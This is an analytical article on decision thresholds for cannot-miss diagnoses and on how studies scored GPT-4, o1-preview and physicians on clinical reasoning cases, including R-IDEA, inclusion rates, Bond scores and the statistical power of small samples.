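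B measures how much acting on the diagnosis helps the patient, not how severe the disease is. It is zero for a fatal disease that nobody can treat or ease, so a diagnosis counts as cannot-miss only if recognising it promptly helps. The benefit seems to be large for several diseases. Newman-Toker and colleagues cite studies that associate a correct initial diagnosis with about a fivefold reduction in death or disability from ischaemic stroke, and about a twofold reduction for a ruptured abdominal aortic aneurysm. Some of the difference may arise because patients with missed diagnoses are unusual in other ways.

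Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, apply the formula to ADNEX, a statistical model that estimates the risk of an ovarian tumour being cancerous. They assume that 95% of women with an undetected cancer die or suffer severe harm, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is detected, so B is 95 − 15 = 80. They also assume that needless surgery seriously harms 5% of women, so C is 5. The threshold is therefore 5/(80 + 5), or about 6%. B is only 16 times C here because the action is an operation rather than a blood test.

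They also calculated that a 31% threshold would misclassify the fewest women. Among 1,000 women like those in their data, 410 would have cancer. Raising the threshold from 6% to 31% would reduce the number of women misclassified from 238 to about 138, but it would increase the number of missed cancers from 8 to about 49.

### Considering, testing and treating

"Acting" can mean anything from asking a question to opening the chest, and each action has its own threshold. When a test is available, there are two probabilities to calculate: one at which testing becomes better than doing nothing, and a higher one at which treating immediately becomes better than testing. Kohn (2009), in *Derivation of No Treat-Test and Test-Treat Probability Thresholds*, derives both by comparing the expected costs of the three strategies. If T is the cost of the test itself, including any harm it does, then

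start testing at p = [(1 − specificity) × C + T] / [sensitivity × B + (1 − specificity) × C]

treat without testing at p = [specificity × C − T] / [(1 − sensitivity) × B + specificity × C]

Suppose a treatment has B = 100 and C = 10, and a test has T = 0.5 and a sensitivity and specificity of 90%. Without the test, the physician should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 9%. With it, the physician should do nothing below 1.6%, test between 1.6% and 45%, and treat without testing above 45%. An accurate test with a low T therefore lowers the probability at which the physician should act, and spares many patients a treatment they don't need.

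A disease is worth considering at an even lower probability. For a patient with a 1% chance of aortic dissection, a good answer would name dissection as a possibility, might recommend a scan, and would not recommend surgery. Anyone testing for omissions has to specify which of these steps they are scoring.

In practice, physicians' thresholds vary. Ebell, Locatelli and Senn, in *A novel approach to the determination of clinical decision thresholds* (2015), gave 200 clinicians online vignettes with randomly varied probabilities of disease and asked whether they would rule the disease out, order tests or rule it in. For acute coronary syndrome, US physicians started testing at a 3.8% probability of disease and Swiss physicians at 0.7%, though chance could explain that difference. US physicians were willing to treat without further tests at 76% and Swiss physicians at 58%, a difference less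 likely to be due to chance.

For pulmonary embolism, researchers have used Pauker and Kassirer's method to set the testing threshold, the probability below which doctors can stop looking for a clot, at 1.8%. *Ruling out Pulmonary Embolism in Patients with High Pretest Probability* applied the method to patients who seemed likely to have a clot, and found that a negative CT scan was not enough to rule one out, even together with a negative blood test.

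### How many misses emergency physicians accept

A physician who never sent home a patient with a dangerous disease would have to test or admit almost everyone, so emergency medicine must tolerate some misses. PERC, a widely used rule for pulmonary embolism, lets physicians skip testing when a patient seems unlikely to have a clot and meets every item on a short checklist. *Prospective multicenter evaluation of PERC* (Kline et al., 2008) evaluated the rule in 8,138 patients. According to the clinical reference site MDCalc, 1.0% of the low-risk patients who passed the checklist had a clot within 45 days, below the 1.8% threshold for testing. The rule is cautious, since it correctly clears only about 22% of low-risk patients who don't have a clot.

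In 2018, the American College of Emergency Physicians adopted a policy that accepts a miss rate of 1% to 2% for major cardiac events within 30 days, meaning death, a heart attack or a procedure to reopen or bypass an artery. Many clinicians want a much lower rate. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, surveyed 126 people at an emergency medicine conference in 2021. Half would accept only 0.01% to 0.1%, and 31% were comfortable with the policy's rate. The respondents were a small, self-selected fraction of the 2,187 people who watched the conference online, but a survey at the same event three years earlier had produced similar answers.

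If these rates are treated as decision thresholds, a rate of 1% implies that a miss is about 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and a rate of 0.1% implies that it is about 1,000 times as bad. The higher ratio may partly reflect the consequences for the physician. Samuels and colleagues suggest that fear of litigation plays a role, and they point out that in one study 58% of these cardiac events were artery procedures rather than deaths or heart attacks.

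Accepted miss rates usually measure how often patients whom a physician sends home turn out to have the disease, and most of those patients were never ill. The dangerous-miss rate is the share of patients with the disease whose diagnosis is missed. The two rates cannot be compared directly, although Newman-Toker and colleagues compare their finding that clinicians miss about 11% of dangerous diseases with the 0.5% to 1% that experts consider acceptable.

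### Two models and 1,000 patients

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Suppose 1,000 patients arrive at an emergency department and 20 of them have a dangerous disease. Model A misses 10 of the dangerous cases and raises 90 false alarms, for a total of 100 errors. Model B misses one and raises 149 false alarms, for a total of 150. The table also includes two rules that require no medical knowledge. The last column counts each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 100.

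| | Dangerous misses | False alarms | Accuracy | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 90 | 90% | 1,090 |
| Model B | 1 | 149 | 85% | 249 |
| Raise the alarm for nobody | 20 | 0 | 98% | 2,000 |
| Raise the alarm for everybody | 0 | 980 | 2% | 980 |

Model A is more accurate than model B, but its errors do more than four times as much harm. Declaring every patient safe would be the most accurate option, but it would miss all 20 patients who are in danger. At this weight, even treating every patient as an emergency does slightly less harm than following model A.

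The models' ranking depends on the weight given to a miss. If a miss counts w times as much as a false alarm, the totals are 10w + 90 for model A and w + 149 for model B, which are equal when w is 59/9, or about 6.6. Below that weight, model A is better. By Pauker and Kassirer's formula, a weight of 6.6 corresponds to a threshold of about 13%, so anyone who prefers model A must be willing to ignore a dangerous disease until its probability reaches 13%. Some physicians might accept that threshold if the next step is a risky operation, but few would if it is a blood test.

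The same numbers show why a miss rate among patients sent home can be falsely reassuring. Model A clears 900 patients, of whom 10 (1.1%) are dangerously ill. This would satisfy a standard of 1% to 2%, although the model has missed half of the patients who needed help. Even the rule that clears everybody would just meet the standard, at 2%. Model B clears 832 patients and misses one, a rate of 0.12%, which would be slightly too high for half of the clinicians in the survey.

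### Overtesting

One objection to measuring omissions is that it rewards doctors and models for ordering every test they can think of, and tests can harm patients. A CT scan exposes the patient to radiation, the contrast dye can cause an allergic reaction, and the images may show harmless abnormalities that lead to further tests. In Relias Media's *Emergency Clinicians More Worried About Patient Harm Than Lawsuits*, Landon argues that the harm and cost of pursuing unimportant findings can continue for years and far outweigh the benefit of the few early diagnoses that low-yield scans provide. Admitting a patient as a precaution also has risks. Samuels and colleagues cite a 2014 US government report in which 4% of hospital patients acquired an infection during their stay.

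The calculation already includes these harms as C and T. If a scan is more dangerous than a physician had assumed, the threshold rises and fewer patients should have one. The objection does show that nobody should judge a model by its omissions alone. The rule that raises the alarm for everybody has no misses, so it would rank first on that measure, and a model could score well in the same way by listing every dangerous disease. Newman-Toker and colleagues, whose work is largely about missed diagnoses, say that trading false negatives for false positives does not count as improving diagnosis. They want methods that reduce both. Omissions and unnecessary action therefore need separate scores.

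### Alarms that clinicians ignore

Clinicians who receive too many false alarms may start ignoring true ones too, and the model then helps fewer patients than its measured sensitivity suggests. Hospitals that use prediction software already have to allow for this. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare*, a paper on hospital prediction tools, describes showing clinical teams how many alerts they would receive, and how many patients they would catch, at each of several thresholds. One way to choose a threshold is to fix the number of alerts per true case, for example at two or three.

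Both models in the example would be far noisier than that. Model A raises 100 alarms to find 10 patients, or 10 for each true case, and model B raises 168 to find 19, or about 9. Model B is slightly more reliable per alarm, but it interrupts clinicians more often. Suppose clinicians respond to all of model A's alarms but ignore some of model B's, unable to tell the true ones from the false. At a weight of 100 to 1, model B remains better until they ignore about 48% of its alarms. Fatigue on that scale is possible, but it depends on the department, and a written test cannot measure it. Researchers can at least publish the number of alarms with the number of misses, so that hospitals can judge whether their staff would cope.

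### Whose weights?

Any single weight can be disputed, because the harm of each error depends on the patient and the health system. Wynants and colleagues note that where specialists have long waiting lists, a false alarm also delays care for someone who needs it. They suggest a risk-averse person might want ovarian surgery at a 1% risk of cancer, below the 6% threshold their own figures imply.

*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) builds the patient's values into the formula by multiplying the harm of treatment by how much the patient minds it relative to the disease. Suppose an untreated clot would seriously harm 40% of patients, a blood thinner prevents three quarters of this harm, and the drug seriously harms 3%. The threshold for treatment is then a 0.03 / (0.75 × 0.4), or 10%, probability of a clot. It rises to 20% for a patient who considers a major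 bleed twice as bad as the harm from the clot.

This is a good reason not to build one official weight into a benchmark, but it isn't a reason to use plain accuracy, which weights both errors equally. Wynants and colleagues point out that minimizing misclassifications assumes the two errors are equally bad, which is rarely appropriate. They recommend reporting a prediction model's results at several thresholds. The equivalent for a diagnostic test is to publish the number of misses and false alarms, and to state the weight at which the ranking of the models changes. Readers who disagree about whether a missed dissection is 50 or 500 times as bad as an unnecessary scan would still both choose model B, since both weights are far above 6.6, where the ranking changes.

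## Reasoning quality and dangerous diagnoses named on the same 20 cases

Two studies scored the same written answers for the quality of their reasoning and for the cannot-miss diagnoses they named. Both used 20 teaching cases from NEJM Healer, and the later study compared a newer model with the physicians' answers from the earlier one. The newer model's reasoning scores were far higher than all the others, but it did not name significantly more of the cannot-miss diagnoses. The importance of this contrast depends on what earns points on the reasoning scale and on how much so few cases can show.

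### The Healer cases

At each of Healer's four stages, the user selects the relevant findings, sums up the problem in a sentence and ranks the possible diagnoses. Lecturio's *A Quick Start Guide to the Healer virtual-patient encounter* follows a 51-year-old man. At triage, he is suddenly breathless at rest and has low blood oxygen but no fever. His history adds smoking, weight gain and swollen legs. By the last stage, signs of excess fluid and an enlarged heart on imaging point to heart failure. The software locks each list before it shows the next stage, so a user who overlooked heart failure at triage cannot add it to that list later.

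Healer's guide instructs users to include "can't miss" diseases, which it defines as those that threaten life or limb. Under Healer's own marking, users lose points for leaving out a disease the experts considered. They also lose points for being more specific than the evidence allows, for example by naming a particular type of heart attack before anyone has recorded an ECG.

The researchers asked physicians and models to write out and justify their diagnoses at every stage and graded the writing on the R-IDEA scale. They separately counted the cannot-miss diagnoses in the triage answers. According to MDedge's *AI Surpasses Harvard Docs on Clinical Reasoning Test*, the cases involve common problems such as sore throat, headache, abdominal pain, cough and chest pain. This makes them much closer to ordinary practice than the rare diseases of the Boston conferences.

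### What the R-IDEA score rewards

R-IDEA (Revised-IDEA) is based on IDEA, a tool for grading medical students' hospital admission notes that gave raters little guidance on what earned each point. Schaye, Miller and colleagues added explicit criteria in *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool*. Four physicians at a New York medical centre worked through 90 notes in three rounds, discussing those they disagreed on. Agreement between raters rose from 0.55 on the original tool to 0.84 on the revised one, where 1 is perfect agreement, although the first figure comes from only 15 notes.

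The revised score has four parts, which add up to 10 points. To see how they work, consider again the invented 58-year-old woman with sudden chest pain two weeks after a knee replacement, whose cannot-miss diagnoses were pulmonary embolism, heart attack and aortic dissection. Suppose that she also has no fever or cough, and that one physician writes:

> A 58-year-old woman with high blood pressure and a recent knee replacement has acute postoperative chest pain and breathlessness that began today. Pulmonary embolism is most likely because she has just had surgery and became breathless suddenly. Pneumonia is less likely because she has no fever or cough. Pleurisy is least likely.

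Another physician, in more of a hurry, writes only: "Chest pain. Heart attack, pulmonary embolism, aortic dissection."

| Part of the score | What earns full marks | Longer answer | Shorter answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary (0–4) | One point each for key risk factors, main complaint, time course, and precise medical terms | 4 | 1 |
| Differential diagnosis (0–2) | A list that is explicit and explicitly ranked | 2 | 1 |
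| Explanation of the leading diagnosis (0–2) | At least two findings that bear on it | 2 | 0 |
| Alternatives explained (0–2) | At least two findings that bear on one or more alternatives | 2 | 0 |
| **R-IDEA score** | | **10** | **2** |
| **Inclusion rate** | | **1 of 3** | **3 of 3** |

The longer answer is very clearly written but omits two diseases that could kill the patient. The shorter one would earn a medical student a poor mark, but a colleague who read it would know which dangers to check for. The R-IDEA criteria allow the longer answer to score higher. Although the instructions for the differential tell raters to look for diagnoses that are unlikely but important to consider, the points depend only on whether the list is explicit and ranked. Even if a strict rater took off a point for the omissions, the longer answer would still score 9 out of 10.

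This is reasonable for a scale that Schaye and colleagues designed to give trainees useful feedback on their notes. They did not have the patients' full charts, so they rated whether a note demonstrated reasoning and not whether the reasoning was accurate, though they expected a supervising physician to judge both. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review of such scales, describes R-IDEA as a measure of how well a clinician writes reasoning down. Readers make a mistake if they treat a high score as evidence that an answer is safe.

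Scores on this scale also depend on effort. In 252 real notes by residents and fellows, the average score was 5.75, and the weakest part was the explanation of alternatives, at 0.49 out of 2. Schaye and colleagues attribute this to trainees spending less time on that part, not to the lack of a separate skill. A language model can write a paragraph on every alternative in seconds, so it may earn points that a busy physician could have earned with more time.

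*ClinDEF* (2025), a framework for evaluating models' clinical reasoning, handles omissions differently. It marks the differential out of 10, and an answer gets zero if it fails to consider the most dangerous diagnosis for the symptom, such as bleeding around the brain in a patient with a headache. This is much closer to a test of cannot-miss diagnoses, but it can be hard to apply. The longer answer above names pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), which the same criteria list among the lethal but treatable conditions a top answer should include. Whether that answer deserves zero depends on whether the grader thinks aortic dissection is more dangerous than pulmonary embolism.

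### GPT-4 against 39 physicians

Stephanie Cabral, then a resident in Boston, led the earlier study, *Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians*. Her team recruited 21 attendings and 18 residents in internal medicine at two academic medical centres and randomly assigned each one of the 20 cases, so about one attending and one resident answered each case. GPT-4 received the same instructions and answered all 20 cases in August 2023, according to HealthDay's *ChatGPT Capable of Clinical Reasoning* (2024). GPT-4's results are now mainly of historical interest. The physicians' answers matter more, because they became the standard for the later study.

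GPT-4 had a median R-IDEA score of 10, compared with 9 for attendings and 8 for residents. Healio's *Q&A* (2024) with Adam Rodman, the study's corresponding author, also gives the interquartile ranges, which contain the middle half of the scores: 9 to 10 for GPT-4, 6 to 10 for attendings and 4 to 9 for residents. The physicians' scores therefore varied much more than GPT-4's.

Cabral and colleagues also estimated the probability of a high score, which they defined as 8 or more, whereas Schaye's team had used 6 as the threshold for a high-quality note. The estimates were 0.99 for GPT-4, 0.76 for attendings and 0.56 for residents. The physician estimates are imprecise because there was about one attending and one resident per case. The 95% confidence intervals were 0.51 to 1 for attendings and 0.23 to 0.9 for residents, so the data can't establish that attendings' written reasoning is better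 than residents'.

The researchers found incorrect reasoning in 2.8% of the residents' responses, compared with 13.8% of GPT-4's and 12.5% of the attendings'. With four responses per case, these percentages correspond to 2 of 72, 11 of 80 and 10 of 80. Mitchell (2024) reports in *Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study*, a statement from Rodman's hospital, that the difference between GPT-4 and the residents was statistically significant. Rodman told Healio that the model's errors were all minor, and some "so minor you would accuse us of serious nitpicking". One possible reason for the residents' low rate is that they wrote less. The measure counts any response with a mistake in it, and someone who explains more has more chances to make one.

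These errors confirm that R-IDEA does not measure accuracy. If almost all of GPT-4's responses scored 8 or more, almost all of the 11 with incorrect reasoning must have too.

GPT-4 and the physicians were similar in diagnostic accuracy and in the share of cannot-miss diagnoses they included, so the model led only in how it presented its reasoning. Rodman thought its lists of diagnoses were good and that it almost always picked out the relevant findings, but he found the answers "a bit unfocused" and sometimes too general. He also pointed out that, although the cases contain red herrings, they were easier than practice in one respect, because someone had already collected and organized the information.

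### o1-preview on the same cases

Brodeur and colleagues gave the 20 cases to o1-preview, again asking for a summary, a ranked differential and a justification at each of the four stages. Two attending internists scored the 80 responses and agreed on 79. A third physician settled the disagreement.

o1-preview achieved a perfect score on 78 of its 80 responses. GPT-4 had done so on 47 of 80, attendings on 28 of 80 and residents on 16 of 72. (An earlier preprint of the article gives 16 of 80 for residents, but only 18 residents took part, and four responses from each makes 72.)

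| | Median R-IDEA score | Perfect R-IDEA scores | Responses with incorrect reasoning | Triage answers scored for cannot-miss diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 10 | 78 of 80 (98%) | Not reported | 18 |
| GPT-4 | 10 | 47 of 80 (59%) | 13.8% | 18 |
| Attendings | 9 | 28 of 80 (35%) | 12.5% | 18 |
| Residents | 8 | 16 of 72 (22%) | 2.8% | 16 |

Brodeur and colleagues report that chance would produce each of o1-preview's leads less than once in 10,000 times. This probably overstates the strength of the evidence, because the responses are not independent. Each physician wrote four of them about one patient, and someone who explains alternatives well at triage will probably do so again after the physical examination. But even if each case counted only once, o1-preview would lead the attendings on this scale by roughly 19 out of 20 to 7 out of 20, which is still very unlikely to be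 chance.

It is less clear whether o1-preview's improvement over GPT-4 matters. GPT-4 already scored 8 or more almost every time, so most of the improvement came from turning 8s and 9s into 10s. A response might gain that last point by mentioning a second finding that counts against pneumonia. The preprint notes that o1-preview tends to be wordy, which could have raised its scores. Because 78 of o1-preview's 80 responses received the maximum score, the scale has almost no room left to show whether any later model is better.

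The researchers compared o1-preview's triage answers with the earlier study's lists of cannot-miss diagnoses. The model included a median proportion of 0.92 of these diagnoses (interquartile range 0.62 to 1.0), which was not significantly higher than the proportion for GPT-4, attendings or residents.

Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge the result among their study's limitations, where they call cannot-miss diagnoses "crucial" and describe them as an area without robust improvement over earlier models. They are less careful in the abstract, where they write that the model outperformed physicians "in all experiments". That is true of the main measure in the Healer experiment but not of cannot-miss diagnoses. In the preprint, they had made the opposite error, reporting that they observed no improvement in triage diagnosis. A difference that is not statistically significant may still be an improvement,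 and the sample was too small to tell.

### A median of 0.92

The lower end of o1-preview's range matters more for safety than its near-perfect median. In about a quarter of the cases (four or five of the 18), the model named 62% or less of the listed cannot-miss diagnoses. In a case with three to five such diagnoses, that means it left out at least two.

With 18 cases, the median is the midpoint between the ninth and tenth values, and the midpoint between 5/6 and 1 rounds to the median of 0.92. If those were the two values, the model named every listed danger in nine cases and missed at least one in the other nine. This reconstruction is only plausible, because longer lists could produce the same median in other ways. But it suggests that the model's answers were complete in some cases and noticeably incomplete in others, which an average would hide.

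These figures also don't show which diseases the model omitted or how urgent they were. Missing one of two listed diseases also lowers a model's score more than missing one of six. A hospital considering such a model would find the names of the omitted diseases more useful than the median.

### How large a gap could 18 cases reveal?

Statisticians call the chance that a study will detect a real difference its power, and researchers usually aim for at least 80%. For two groups of equal size, the smallest difference that a study has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

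smallest detectable gap = (1.96 + 0.84) × s × √(2/n)

where n is the number of answers in each group and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. The 1.96 comes from the usual significance threshold of 0.05, and the 0.84 from the 80% power.

The article does not give the standard deviation, s, but it can be estimated from the interquartile range of 0.38. In a bell-shaped distribution, the interquartile range is about 1.35 standard deviations, so s is about 0.38/1.35, or 0.28. This estimate is rough because the real scores are bunched near 1 instead of following a bell shape. If the other groups' scores vary about as much as o1-preview's, the smallest detectable gap with n = 18 is 2.8 × 0.28 × 0.33, or about 0.26.

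The study could reliably detect only a very large difference between o1-preview and the attendings. Averaging o1-preview's median and quartiles gives a mean inclusion rate of about 0.85, so it missed roughly 15% of the listed dangerous diagnoses in a typical case. The attendings would have had to miss about 41% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they had missed 30%, twice the model's rate, the chance would have been about one in three.

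The actual test was probably stricter. According to the preprint, the researchers compared the groups in pairs and applied a Holm-Bonferroni correction, which limits false positives by requiring stronger evidence when there are several comparisons. Four groups make six pairs, so the largest difference needs a p-value below 0.05/6, or about 0.008. This raises the smallest detectable gap to about 0.32.

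Everyone answered the same cases, so the researchers could have detected a smaller gap by comparing the model and the physician case by case, which removes the variation caused by differences in case difficulty. If scores on the same case have a correlation of 0.5, this matched comparison could detect a gap of about 0.18.

| Analysis of 18 answers per group | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
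|---|---|
| Matched by case, one comparison | 0.18 |
| Unmatched, one comparison | 0.26 |
| Unmatched, strictest of six comparisons | 0.32 |

All three figures scale with the assumed standard deviation. If the standard deviation were 0.20 instead of 0.28, the middle figure would fall to 0.19. Under any reasonable assumption, 18 cases are too few to detect a gap of 0.05 or 0.10, which could still matter a great deal across thousands of patients.

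The score also has a ceiling of 1, so even a perfect model might have come out as "not significantly higher" than GPT-4. If GPT-4's mean was also about 0.85, a successor that named every listed danger in all 18 cases would beat it by only 0.15. Under the same assumptions, the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) would be about 0.03, which would pass the usual threshold but not the corrected one.

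### Why the result does not show equivalence

These results do not show that o1-preview and the physicians are equally good at naming dangerous diseases. To show that, researchers would have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, and then find that the whole confidence interval lies within that margin. Even if the observed difference between o1-preview and the attendings had been exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would have run from about 0.18 in the model's favour to 0.18 in the attendings', so either could be missing far fewer dangerous diseases than the other.

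The Healer experiment had 18 cases, but showing equivalence with a margin of 0.10 and the same standard deviation would take about 135 per group, or about 67 if the researchers matched the answers by case.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, makes the same point about a different experiment, in which physicians diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8. According to the review, this result rules out a large benefit but not a modest one, and it isn't evidence of equivalence. For the cannot-miss comparison, the article marks each difference as not significant but gives no confidence intervals.

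The two Healer studies share data, so their failures to find a difference are not independent. Of the 70 triage answers in the later comparison, 52 came from GPT-4 and the physicians in the earlier study, and only o1-preview's 18 were new. If the one attending who worked on a case was unusually thorough, that attending's answer counted against both models.

The R-IDEA reasoning scores were also more likely to show a significant difference than the inclusion rate for cannot-miss diagnoses, because they covered 80 responses from each model and the inclusion rate covered 18. The share of responses with perfect reasoning scores rose from 59% to 98% between the models, but any gain in cannot-miss diagnoses was too small to detect in 18 cases. The reasoning scores alone would not have shown this, so they should not be used as a substitute for checking the lists of diagnoses.

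### Physicians from an earlier study

Some critics object to the whole comparison because Brodeur and colleagues did not recruit new physicians for the Healer cases. In *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, the text of a letter responding to the *Science* article, allenlimd points out that five of the article's six experiments compare the model with physicians from earlier publications. Differences in period, grading standards or participants could therefore be mistaken for differences in ability.

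In an introduction posted above the letter, allenlimd adds that those physicians worked on different cases, but the Healer experiment reused the same 20. The difference in period is a minor concern here, because physicians in 2023 knew as well as physicians today that chest pain can mean a heart attack.

Grading is a more serious problem, because the two internists who scored o1-preview did not write the earlier study, and all 80 responses they scored came from the model. If they graded slightly more generously than the earlier graders, all the model's scores would be too high. Counting perfect scores makes the comparison especially sensitive to this, because the attendings' median was 9 and one extra point would have made many of their responses perfect. In a fair test, the same people would grade the old and new responses, mixed together with their sources hidden. Still, a one-point difference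 could hardly explain the whole gap between the model and the residents, a quarter of whose responses scored 4 or less.

The inclusion rate is less vulnerable to generous grading because graders only have to check whether a disease on the list appears in the answer, rather than judge a summary. They must still decide whether "acute coronary syndrome" counts as naming a heart attack. If the design does favour the model, the model's lack of a clear lead on this measure is even more telling.

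allenlimd also argues that the model's advantage is largest where a scoring system rewards long lists and smallest where it rewards focused judgment, and gives cannot-miss diagnoses as an example of the latter. That example does not fit well, because the inclusion rate has no penalty for extra diagnoses and so favours long lists too. Despite its wordiness, o1-preview still left out a substantial share of the dangers in several cases, which is a more worrying result than the letter suggests.

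The choice of physicians raises another doubt, which new graders would not resolve. The physicians were volunteers from two teaching hospitals, and each group had about one per case, so nobody can separate the difficulty of a case from the skill of the physician assigned to it. Several physicians per case would be better. The studies also share several authors, including Rodman, Cabral and Raja-Elie Abdulnour, who works for the Massachusetts Medical Society, the owner of Healer. Mitchell reports that Abdulnour receives no royalties from Healer and that the society did not fund the 2024 study. The overlap in authors probably made the methods more consistent, but it also means no independent team has repeated the experiment.

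### Newer models

o1-preview is now more than two years old, but no later model appears to have a published score on the Healer cannot-miss lists. Researchers have continued to use R-IDEA. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) applied an adapted version to 17 models that write out their thinking before they answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 graded 1,008 of these thinking traces, and one of the researchers checked a random sample of 50.

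Those scores cannot fill the gap because they come from different cases, which have no lists of cannot-miss diagnoses. They also measure the model's thinking rather than the answer a physician would read. A model might get credit for including aortic dissection as an alternative in its thinking, then leave it out of the final list.

Current models may well name more of the dangerous diagnoses than o1-preview did. Testing this would require only 18 triage answers per model and the existing lists, but a result from so few cases would be just as hard to interpret. Adding another hundred cases, with several physicians on each, would be far more useful than testing another model on the same 18.

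## When a list of possible diagnoses is good enough

A report that a model "got the diagnosis" can mean several things. Take the invented 58-year-old woman with chest pain after a knee replacement, and suppose the hospital eventually finds a pulmonary embolism. A model had suggested five possibilities, in this order: pneumonia, pulmonary embolism, heart attack, pleurisy and a strained muscle. There are four questions to ask about this list:

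1. Is the true diagnosis on it? Yes.
2. Is the true diagnosis first? No, it is second.
3. Are the dangerous alternatives there? Only in part, because aortic dissection is missing.
4. Is the list short enough to use? Yes.

Most published scores cover only the first or second question. Some studies seem to conflict on how well models diagnose because they scored different questions.

### Recall and precision

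Two measures cover most of this ground:

recall = relevant diagnoses on the list / all relevant diagnoses

precision = relevant diagnoses on the list / all diagnoses on the list

"Relevant" can mean the one true diagnosis or all the cannot-miss diagnoses for the patient. Under the second meaning, recall is the same as the inclusion rate. For the woman, the cannot-miss diagnoses are pulmonary embolism, heart attack and aortic dissection. The table compares the five-item list with a 30-item list that includes all three, and with the five-item list plus dissection.

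| | Dangers named | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 items | 2 of 3 | 67% | 40% |
| 30 items | 3 of 3 | 100% | 10% |
| 5 items plus aortic dissection | 3 of 3 | 100% | 50% |

The five-item list omits one dangerous diagnosis and includes three unneeded items, while the 30-item list omits none and includes 27 unneeded items. The two lists are equally good if omitting a danger is 24 times as bad as including an unneeded item. Most physicians would probably consider an omission much worse than that and prefer the long list, since an unneeded item takes only a little time to read unless it leads someone to order a test.

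However, this assumes that the physician reads all 30 items. If dissection is number 23 and the physician stops at ten, the long list is no safer than the short one. Some older software addressed this by marking the dangerous diagnoses. Isabel, for example, put red markers on them in lists of up to 100 diagnoses, according to *Evaluation of medical decision support systems (DDX generators) using real medical cases*. A better solution, shown in the last row of the table, is to add the one missing dangerous diagnosis to the short list and leave out the other 24 items.

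Physicians' own lists tend to be short. Baker, Perov and colleagues (2020), in *A Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Human Doctors*, had seven general practitioners question colleagues acting out 100 vignettes. When only the disease on which each vignette was based counted as correct, the doctors' average recall was 83.9% and their average precision was 43.6%, which implies about two diagnoses per list. One doctor had a recall of 90.0% and a precision of 33.9%, while another did better on both, at 93.8% and 53.5%. These two doctors did not see all the same vignettes, but the comparison suggests that a good diagnostician can miss fewer diseases without making the list longer.

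The study also tested diagnostic software from Babylon Health, the company that employed most of the researchers. The software used explicit probabilities, not a language model, and its recall and precision were close to the doctors' averages. Even so, one of three judges rated only 52% of its lists "okay" or better, compared with at least 76.9% for every doctor. When the researchers adjusted the software to give shorter lists, which lowered its recall somewhat, this judge and one other rated the lists markedly higher. Readers evidently care about length, which many of the scores used for language models don't take into account.

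### The Bond score

The usual scale for grading a differential diagnosis is the Bond score, which runs from 0 to 5 and has no score of 1. Kanjee and colleagues published an example of each score from GPT-4's answers to the Boston case conferences:

| Score | Meaning | True diagnosis | Closest suggestion, or first choice if none was close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | The actual diagnosis is on the list | Brain inflammation from Behçet disease | Neuro-Behçet disease |
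| 4 | Something very close is on the list | Heart muscle infection with *Listeria* bacteria | Other forms of heart muscle inflammation |
| 3 | Something closely related that might have helped | Infection with *Erysipelothrix* bacteria | Other bacterial skin infections |
| 2 | Something related but unlikely to help | Inflammation from protein deposits in the brain's blood vessels | Other inflammatory brain diseases |
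| 0 | Nothing close | A rare form of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease | Valley fever, a fungal infection |

The score does not depend on the order of the list. When Brodeur and colleagues gave o1-preview the *Erysipelothrix* case, it ranked anthrax first, tularemia second and the true diagnosis third. The answer scored 5, the same as if the true diagnosis had been first.

On all 143 conferences, the model's success rate depends heavily on the definition of success:

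| What counts as success | o1-preview |
|---|---|
| The correct diagnosis is first | 52% |
| The correct diagnosis is anywhere on the list | 78.3% |
| The list has at least a related diagnosis that might have helped | 97.9% |

All three figures describe the same answers. The last, 97.9%, includes 28 conferences in which the model never named the correct diagnosis, so quoting it as the model's accuracy is misleading. Two physicians graded the lists independently and gave the same score in 84% of cases, which is reasonable for a scale that relies on words such as "close" and "helpful".

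### Rare puzzles and common dangers

These are impressive results on very hard cases, but they are weak evidence of whether a model would list a heart attack or a blood clot when it should, mainly because the Bond score is based on a single target diagnosis. GPT-4's list for the patient with Behçet disease also included bacterial meningitis, which can kill within a day, but the list would still have scored 5 without it.

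The choice of cases adds to the problem. Kanjee and colleagues describe the conferences as "best understood as diagnostic puzzles", and they excluded cases that were not diagnostic dilemmas. A patient whose chest pain turns out to be an ordinary heart attack is unlikely to become the subject of a conference. The hospital has often ruled out the common emergencies before a case is presented, and the text includes those test results. The task is to name an unusual disease from a great deal of information, whereas a physician in an emergency department often has to suspect a common disease from very little, in a patient who probably has something harmless.

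A model could be good at both tasks, since both draw on medical knowledge. But the 18 Healer cases with lists of cannot-miss diagnoses come closest to the second task. In those cases, o1-preview's median inclusion rate was 0.92, which was not significantly higher than the physicians'.

### Twenty-one models and an 80% failure rate

In April 2026, Rao, Esmail and colleagues published a much less favorable result in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*. They tested 21 models from five developers on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, running each model through every vignette three times. Each vignette proceeds from differential diagnosis to testing, final diagnosis and management. All the models reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but failed to produce an appropriate differential more than 80% of the time, according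 to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a press release from the hospital group Mass General Brigham.

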